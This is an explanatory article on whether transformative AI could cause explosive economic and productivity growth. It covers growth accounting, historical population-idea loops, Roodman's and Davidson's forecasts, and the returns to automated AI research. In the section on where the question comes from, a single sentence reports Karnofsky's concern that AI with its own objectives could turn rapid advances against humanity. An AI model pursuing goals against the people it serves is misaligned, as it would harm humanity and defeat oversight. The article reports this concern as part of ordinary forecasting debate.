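# Would transformative AI cause a productivity explosion, and what would it mean for people?

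## What a productivity explosion is

A productivity explosion is a sustained rise in productivity growth to many times today's pace. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the phrase in a 2021 series of essays arguing that artificial intelligence could cause one this century. Growth economists and AI researchers have debated the idea since, with predictions ranging from an increase barely visible in the statistics to a world economy that doubles every year. They disagree partly because they use the same terms for different events.

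### Output, productivity and growth rates

Output is everything an economy produces in a year, with each good and service weighted by its value. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Money that buyers spend becomes someone's income, so gross world product also equals the world's population times average income, as Tom Davidson explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy.

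Productivity is output per unit of labor and capital, where capital means machines, buildings, energy sources and more or less everything else that is not labor. A bakery that gets 10% more loaves out of the same bakers and ovens has raised its productivity by 10%. A bakery that doubles its loaves by doubling its bakers and ovens has not raised it at all. Economists call the measure that covers all inputs together total factor productivity, or TFP, and in the textbook accounting it is what remains of output growth after the growth of the inputs:

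$$g_Y = g_{TFP} + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of capital and labor, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third in rich countries. If capital grows by 3% a year, labor by 1% and TFP by 1%, output grows by about 2.7%.

Because growth compounds, yearly rates are hard to judge. The doubling time, the number of years output takes to double at a given rate, is easier to grasp.

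| Growth per year | Doubling time | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |

Income per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, and world output at about 3%, according to Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Some people predict the faster rates in the lower rows. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists predictions of 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and yearly doublings in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. The bottom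 right-hand cell is best read as a warning that such a rate might not last long.

### Which AI

Open Philanthropy used the term transformative AI for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser admitted that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. Others have tried to define the term more precisely. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used it to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reserve the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

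Cotra's definition is useful for forecasting but not for asking whether transformative AI would cause explosive growth, since it makes the answer yes automatically. The Industrial Revolution definition has a milder form of the same problem, because it also describes the AI by its effects. Answering the question requires a definition based on what the AI can do.

Karnofsky uses the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It may be one system or many. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky imagines some systems writing papers or designing manufacturing processes, others judging the results, and "manager" systems assigning the work. PASTA could be narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people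 across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid the arguments over AGI. The definition doesn't specify how much faster science would advance, so the claim that PASTA would cause a rapid speed-up needs a separate argument.

### Explosion, acceleration, infinity

Explosive growth, unlike a productivity explosion, has a numerical definition. Davidson defines it as growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the usual rate. At that rate, housing, medicine and software would change as much in one year as they now do in ten. The electrification of Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the pace it would have taken seven years. To reach that pace, new technology would have to spread through the economy faster as well as be invented faster.

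The two kinds of explosion usually travel together in these arguments, but they can come apart. Suppose that robots build robots, and that every hundred robots add thirty more each year after wear and tear. Output then grows by 30% a year although nobody has invented anything and output per robot has not moved. That is explosive growth with flat TFP (output per human worker, a narrower measure, would soar). Trammell and Korinek show the mechanism with the simplest possible production function,

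$$Y = AK + BL$$

in which machines and people are interchangeable and $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With $A$ fixed, reinvestment alone gives steady exponential growth. If inventors keep raising $A$, the growth rate itself climbs.

Economists say growth is accelerating when the growth rate itself rises, which is different from growth being fast. An economy that expands by exactly 30% every year has explosive growth that isn't accelerating. World growth rose from 0.03% to 0.3% a year over several thousand years of early history, by Davidson's figures, an acceleration too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

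Trammell and Korinek distinguish two strengths of accelerating growth in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), an earlier version of their review. In the stronger kind, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which is the mathematical "singularity". For example, if the economy's first doubling takes ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. In the weaker kind, growth speeds up forever but output stays finite on every date. This happens if the doublings take ten years, then ten divided by two, then ten divided by three, and so on, because these times add up without limit.

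Physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, also says that a strict singularity is impossible but a strong acceleration is possible. Karnofsky says on his summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, that standard growth models imply an "economic singularity" this century if some technology fully automates innovation. In *The Duplicator*, however, he concedes that the economy could not reach infinite size, and claims only that growth could become massively faster than anything in history before it reaches its limits.

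A one-off jump in the level of income is at the other end of the scale. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the years to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the middle one, AI makes GDP about 8% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. If the gains stopped there, people would stay 8% richer and growth would return to its old rate. Similarly, in the paper's model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate.

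### Three hard cases

If world output grew by 15% in one year and by the usual few percent ever after, that year would leave people about 13% richer than a 2% trend would have, or six years ahead of schedule. This would be a one-time jump in the level of output, which is neither kind of explosion. But nobody could tell at the time whether the faster growth would last. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches growth of 15% a year by 2030, but their model ends there, so it can't be used to tell whether that growth would continue. In a single country, the growth rate alone isn't enough to identify an explosion either. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, points out that double-digit growth has occurred many times in countries catching up with richer ones.

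The 30% threshold is a convention, and so is how long growth must last to count as sustained. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, calculates that ten years of 20% growth in income per person would bring about 90 years' worth of progress at the twentieth-century pace. That falls short of Davidson's threshold, but it would plainly be an explosion.

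A flood of inventions that GDP does not record is harder to classify. Inventions raise productivity only if people use them to get more from the same work and equipment. If people do, productivity has risen whatever the official statistics show, and the statistics could well miss some of the gain. Korinek and colleagues note that the use of AI in household production lies largely outside GDP. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, by counting huge capital outlays, while understating its wider effect on productivity. So a productivity explosion could in principle happen without explosive growth in recorded GDP. Anyone who claims that this has happened needs other evidence, such as the hours of work that a given result now takes.

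Trammell and Korinek describe how output might also soar while people's consumption does not. In their scenario, machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need human labor in nearly fixed proportions. The stock of machines then multiplies, while consumption grows only as fast as human work improves. New machines are part of output, so this qualifies as explosive growth, though the measured rate would depend on how statisticians priced the abundant machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a bleaker scenario with a similar result, in which AI systems themselves own capital and capture a growing share of the economy. Davidson, whose definition covers both cases, explicitly warns that explosive growth need not be good.

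### Two terms from growth theory

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Ovens, trucks and computers are accumulable because the world can use its output to make more of them. A bakery can also hire another baker, but the world as a whole can't use its output to get more people or land. This is why AI that can replace workers is of interest. If computers could do a worker's job, the world could use its output to get more labor.

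The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If an input's relative price falls by 1% and buyers raise the relative quantity they use by 2%, the elasticity is two. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since a spare left shoe is useless without a right one. Factory-made and handmade goods substitute for each other easily.

The effect of abundant machinery depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above or below one. Suppose an economy starts with equal amounts of machinery and labor, and its machinery then increases a hundredfold. In the standard formula with equal weights, output almost doubles if the elasticity is one half. Even infinite machinery could only double it, because labor is the bottleneck. If the elasticity is two, output rises about thirtyfold. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity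 at no more than one, and they see whether AI would raise it above one as the central question.

### Where the question comes from

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that productivity growth is limited by the number of people available to come up with new ideas. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and raised output further. That loop broke in the modern era because richer societies had fewer children. PASTA, his term for AI that automates scientific and technological advancement, would restore the loop. Output could pay for more AI systems, which could copy themselves and find ways to run still more copies. Karnofsky thought growth might then reach 100% a year or more, and that AI with its own objectives could use the same rapid advances against humanity.

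The other half of the argument was Karnofsky's forecast, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, that something close enough to PASTA had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Davidson had estimated the chance of AGI by the same dates at 8%, 13% and 20%, based on little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

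In December 2026 the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. People still do the rest, so these systems are not yet PASTA. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the transformative economic effects as still to come.

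Progress of that kind bears on when such AI will arrive, but a forecast of an explosion also needs the chance that one would follow. In 2021, Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would drive explosive growth this century. He multiplied a better than 30% chance that human-level AI would come in time by a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow once it did. The second number depends more on economics than on the state of AI, and economists are far from settling it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive". The question is therefore whether an explosion would follow if AI could do the work of research and production.

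## People, ideas and the history of growth

The oldest reason to expect an explosion is the loop described earlier, in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. This loop stopped in the richest countries around 1880.

### How the loop works

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assumed that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. This matters because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Many farmers can use the same plow design at once, even though each needs a separate plow.

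Nonrivalry also explains why better technology raises output more than extra workers or machines alone. A world with twice the workers, fields and factories would make twice as much without any new ideas. If its technology doubled as well, it would make four times as much. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) follows such an economy for two generations. The economy starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and makes one unit of output, which is used to add one unit to each input. Every input has then doubled, so output is four. In the next generation, those four units raise each input from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36; a third generation would multiply output by 49.

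Higher output no longer leads to a larger population. Kremer followed Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until food runs short, so better farming leads to more farmers, not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries before 1500. Those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a model to match both the thousands of years in which living standards barely moved and the enormous rise in consumption per person that followed in less than two centuries.

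### The Duplicator

Karnofsky uses an imaginary machine, the Duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, to show what would happen if output could produce people again. In Karnofsky's version, it instantly copies an adult, including their skills and memories, as often as anyone will pay for it. Children take many years to raise, but with the Duplicator an economy could turn output directly into researchers. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could investigate every idea she has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists.

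Karnofsky's numerical example starts with 100 people who each make one unit of output a year. Every ten units of output pay for one copy. The 100 people have five ideas a year, and each idea raises productivity by 1%. If the copies have ideas at the same rate, the numbers run like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Total output without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
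| 5 | 151 | 1.3 | 189 | 122 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.0 | 607 | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.9 | 6,400 | 198 |

The Duplicator doesn't look revolutionary for the first few years, but output passes 50,000 two years after the table ends. The people in the last column are just as inventive, yet they take about 14 years to double their output once.

The example leaves out two things: ideas may get harder to find, and the machine can't copy everything that an economy needs.

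### When the loop accelerates

Kremer allows for harder ideas with an equation that he took from the economist Charles Jones:

$$\dot A = g\,P\,A^{\varphi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is how much it improves in a year, $P$ is the number of people doing research (for Kremer, everyone) and $g$ is how productive each of them is. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

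$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{g\,P}{A^{\,1-\varphi}}$$

If $\varphi$ is one, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year, as in the last column of the table. If $\varphi$ is below one, that percentage shrinks as technology advances. For the percentage to stay steady, research effort must grow by $1-\varphi$ percent for every 1% improvement in technology.

The evidence puts $\varphi$ well below one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern everywhere they looked. An earlier draft estimated that, overall, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Davidson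 quotes a value of −2.1 for $\varphi$ from their work, which means 3.1% more research for each 1% of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two reasons: people find the easy ideas first, and larger numbers of researchers duplicate work more often.

*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that research effort can grow too. Technology then settles at a growth rate equal to the growth rate of the research workforce divided by $1-\varphi$. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a recent example, saving more or doing more research mainly changes how rich people are in the long run, while population growth determines how fast they get richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes 4% a year as the normal growth rate of the research workforce, so by the same formula, sustaining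 technological progress at ten times the usual pace would require the workforce to grow 40% a year. That is too fast for a human population but might be possible for a population of AI systems.

For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers has to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. In Kremer's model, where population depends on technology, the growth rate of population is proportional to

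$$P^{\,1-\gamma(1-\varphi)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of land. It measures how much extra people get in each other's way. If the exponent is positive, a larger population grows faster and the loop accelerates. With $\varphi$ at −2.1 and a land share of one third, which Kremer calls generous, the exponent is −0.03 and the loop just fails to accelerate. With a land share of one tenth, the exponent is 0.69 and it accelerates strongly. Steeply diminishing returns to research therefore don't settle the matter by themselves. In an economy of copied minds, anything that output could not buy more of would play the part of land. (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a comparable threshold for AI that improves its own software.)

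Suppose the loop does accelerate. If the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, as in the earlier example of a singularity. The tenth would take two weeks and the twentieth 20 minutes, which is too short to build a second world economy. The equation must therefore stop being true before year 40.

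*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how this might happen when AI improves itself. Each new generation probably takes some minimum time to develop, so progress stops speeding up and continues at a high but constant rate. Later, the level of technology also reaches a ceiling. In the example, if no doubling could take less than a year, growth would accelerate for almost 39 years, and output would then double every year until something ran out.

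### Evidence from a million years

If the loop operated in the past, larger populations should have grown faster. Kremer used population estimates going back to one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people. The population grew by less than 0.001% a year until 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s the growth rate was about 2%. Over most of this history, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and from Europe, China and India separately.

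He also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and split the inhabited world into regions that lost contact with each other. Regions with more land presumably started with more people, so they should have invented more by the time Columbus reconnected the two largest regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
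|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without either |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 | The last inhabitants had died out long before |

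The ranking by technology is the same as the ranking by land. Kremer calculates that the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120. But differences in the plants and animals available to domesticate could also explain the ranking. Davidson, who counts the ranking as evidence for the loop, notes that Eurasia seems to have had better ones than Australia. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

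Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, studied output instead of population. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when world output was about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He fitted a model in which the size of the economy affects its growth rate, and random shocks, such as plagues, move output away from its expected path. The model follows the data closely over 12,000 years. When projected forward from 2019, it gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, plus or minus 16 years, and a 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> chance that no explosion ever comes.

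Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. An earlier projection supports his caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote, because people had fewer children.

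Roodman's own tests also show where the model goes wrong. He fitted it to the data up to a given date and checked its prediction for the next date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulated paths, so the model underestimated how suddenly growth would rise in the Industrial Revolution. It has also overestimated growth since 1990. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the actual rate of recent decades. When Davidson built a version that starts from actual recent growth, the median date for the first year of 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2082. The 80% range ran from 2035 to 2870, too wide to be much use as a forecast.

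### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

The ancient data are poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Output figures are worse, because researchers mostly derived them from population, and those figures can't provide independent support for a theory about population. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) relied on a series from the economist Brad De Long, who took a relation between population growth and income that held from about 1850 to 1950 and applied it to earlier times. Roodman's first output figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

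Defenders of the loop reply that better data would not change the forecast much. Roodman moved every figure to the top or bottom of its plausible range, and the median date of explosive growth shifted by less than five years. This is a weak defense because growth was certainly much slower in the past, so an accelerating curve fitted to almost any version of the data will point to an explosion. That leaves open whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped, and Davidson concedes that the true growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE.

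Garfinkel thinks a jump fits at least as well, with growth rising once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons that need not recur. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before then. In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against steady acceleration. Growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. A theory with several phases also has more adjustable numbers, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

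Roodman objected, also in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Kremer's simplest model makes the growth rate exactly proportional to the size of the economy, but a weaker relation still leads to a singularity, only more slowly. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises by a little under half each time output doubles. He agreed, however, that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that these may all be over.

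If growth rose in jumps rather than accelerating continuously, it could jump again. Hanson modeled the past as a series of phases, each with its own steady growth rate. He found that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, it could come within a century and lead to an economy that doubles every two weeks or less. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable best guess if the jumps follow a regular pattern, and admits that his case would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration. The only two such jumps, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, give little basis for predicting the date or size of a third. But they make it hard to argue that growth can't leave its present range, since someone in 1750 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3%.

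### Why growth stopped accelerating

The best evidence against the loop comes from recent, reliable data. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no sign of acceleration, even though the leading countries have spent a rising share of their income on research. Roodman also fitted his model to French income per person, and every figure after 1870 was below the model's median prediction.

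Davidson's explanation is the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as people became richer. Fertility in the leading economies has fallen since about 1880 while incomes have kept rising. Output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer led to more people. Machines and technology alone weren't enough to make growth accelerate. Growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept increasing while ideas got harder to find. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth is ultimately what sustained modern income growth. If so, growth will slow this century as population growth does, unless something else takes the place of people.

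Davidson used several growth models to examine whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case more minds would help less. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if higher output had still led to more people, even with the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. Smaller families would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed easier to find. These results favor the demographic explanation, though only as far as the models are right, since nobody has observed a modern economy in which the population keeps pace with output.

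Both sides would therefore expect the long steady stretch, but it is still a reason not to simply extend Roodman's curve to 2047. Davidson argues that such models deserve trust only if AI systems can replace human workers, which would let output create labor again. His report's main estimate is a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. Its guide to the appendices gives about 30%, so the first number is best read as a minimum.

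East Asian catch-up growth offers some evidence of how quickly a society can change. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, which multiplied its output about 34 times. A very large country can evidently build factories, move workers and adopt new products at that speed for four decades. But China could use technology that richer countries had already developed, so its record is weak evidence of how fast anyone can invent more. Its growth was also about a third of the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive.

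### Why today's growth can't last

Even steady growth can't continue for very long by historical standards. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and people could not leave it in that time even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Energy use would reach a limit sooner. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

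Some readers objected that growth need not use more matter, Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Output measures value, and people might keep finding ways to make life better with the same materials. This is a fair point about the next few centuries, when software and medicine could become far more valuable without using more material. But continued growth over 8,200 years would require a single atom to yield more value each year than the whole world now produces. Karnofsky grants that this is imaginable, but only after a transformation of life far greater than any in history.

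Growth of a few percent a year will almost certainly end within the next 10,000 years. Karnofsky lists three ways it could end: stagnation, explosion, and collapse after a catastrophe. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulation, output exploded, used up the resources and then collapsed.

The calculation doesn't show which of these will happen, or when. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it coming in a given century would be just over 1%. The calculation also doesn't favor an explosion, because a gradual slowdown is equally consistent with the limit. Davidson expects such a slowdown without major progress in AI. An explosion would make the economy reach the limit much sooner. It would take under 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and about 20 years if it doubled every month.

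## Automating research

The loop between people and ideas stopped accelerating once richer societies had fewer children. AI could make it accelerate again, because a company can get more AI researchers by buying chips, or by writing software that runs more of them on the chips it has. This would probably begin with AI research, because the work is nearly all digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

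In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The term now means a self-reinforcing speed-up in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and the research may need things that AI can't supply.

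### How the loop works

AI improves through more and better chips, and through better software, which includes algorithms, training data and code. A company can use new software almost immediately, but new chips need factories and data centers that take years to build. Most studies therefore hold the number of chips fixed and examine whether better software alone could cause an explosion.

Existing chips could already run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The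 leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

A jump in the number of researchers would speed up progress immediately. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much the new researchers improve the software.

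### The condition for acceleration

The idea production equation from the history of growth also applies to software, with one addition for researchers who duplicate each other's work:

$$\dot A = E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software and $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ is proportional to $A$. Replacing $E$ and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of software, with a constant $c$ that depends on the number of chips:

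$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises as software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Economists write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r = 1$, each doubling of effort doubles software once, which supplies just enough new researchers for the next doubling to take the same time.

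Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$, so that twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and the first doubling of software takes a year. Each later doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if $r = 1.5$, and about 1.2 times as long if $r = 0.7$.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
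| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | 25 years |

AI improves AI in every row, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The process accelerates only in the top row, and even there $r$ must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits.

### How large are the returns?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated $r$ for three fields of AI research. It used the number of papers published in each field to measure research effort, and compared this with estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient. The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning,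 in which AI learns by trial and error, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Older kinds of software show a similar spread. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, lists values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Forethought estimated about a 50% chance that software alone would drive accelerating progress.

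A shortcut, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes as the conventional test, is to check whether algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill collected the figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Training efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, so it tripled each year. Staff grew at 0.85 and computing power at 1.3. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, total research effort grew at about 1.15. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is therefore 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

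All these numbers rest on poor data. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates measure how cheaply a company can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply the company can run it. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips, which would make $r$ too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, which would make $r$ too low.

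The speed of an explosion would depend on $\lambda$ as well as $r$. Chan and colleagues average the three fields to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that the speed less than doubles. With the same $r$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

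### Experiments need chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If millions of automated researchers had to share the same chips, each could run very few experiments.

Ho and Whitfill recalculated their results for a fixed number of chips. They assumed an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and computing power, which means that adding researchers always helps, but less than adding both would. Since about two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, only a third of the original returns remain. Their estimates of the returns fall from 1.9 to about 0.6 and from 1.2 to 0.4, which is too low for a software explosion.

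If the elasticity is below one, there is also an upper limit on the speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity is about 0.83. Software progress could then become at most about 30 times faster, no matter how many or how capable the AI researchers were. That limit is high, because a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

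Nobody knows the elasticity. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending largely on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they do, the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone. More efficient software would not help in that case, because it would make the largest models bigger by the same factor as it reduced the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. If small experiments can predict what will work in large models, as they sometimes already do, a fixed supply of chips is much less of an obstacle.

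Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. A team that rules out bad ideas before testing them needs fewer chips, and some improvements to algorithms may need no experiments at all. There is little data on how many chips this could save. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

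A fixed supply of chips could also stop progress if new algorithms only help in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. A company that stopped adding chips might therefore gain little from its best new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best arguments against a self-sustaining acceleration, because algorithmic progress has historically depended on adding computing power. They also point out that data on the computing power used for training have been scarce since 2024, so outsiders can't easily check whether this is still true.

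### Training takes time

A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a strict singularity, in which capability becomes infinite by a finite date, is impossible unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks toward zero fast enough. Growth can still accelerate even if the rounds never get shorter. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first four multiply AI's capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, AI is 1,024 times as capable, but its capability will still be finite on any later date.

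Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how the length of each round of improvement limits growth. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement in the next round, and there are four rounds a year, the effect can grow at most about fivefold a year. Adding researchers can't raise that limit. Epoch AI similarly argues that some research has to happen in sequence, so a million researchers can't do in a day what a thousand do in years.

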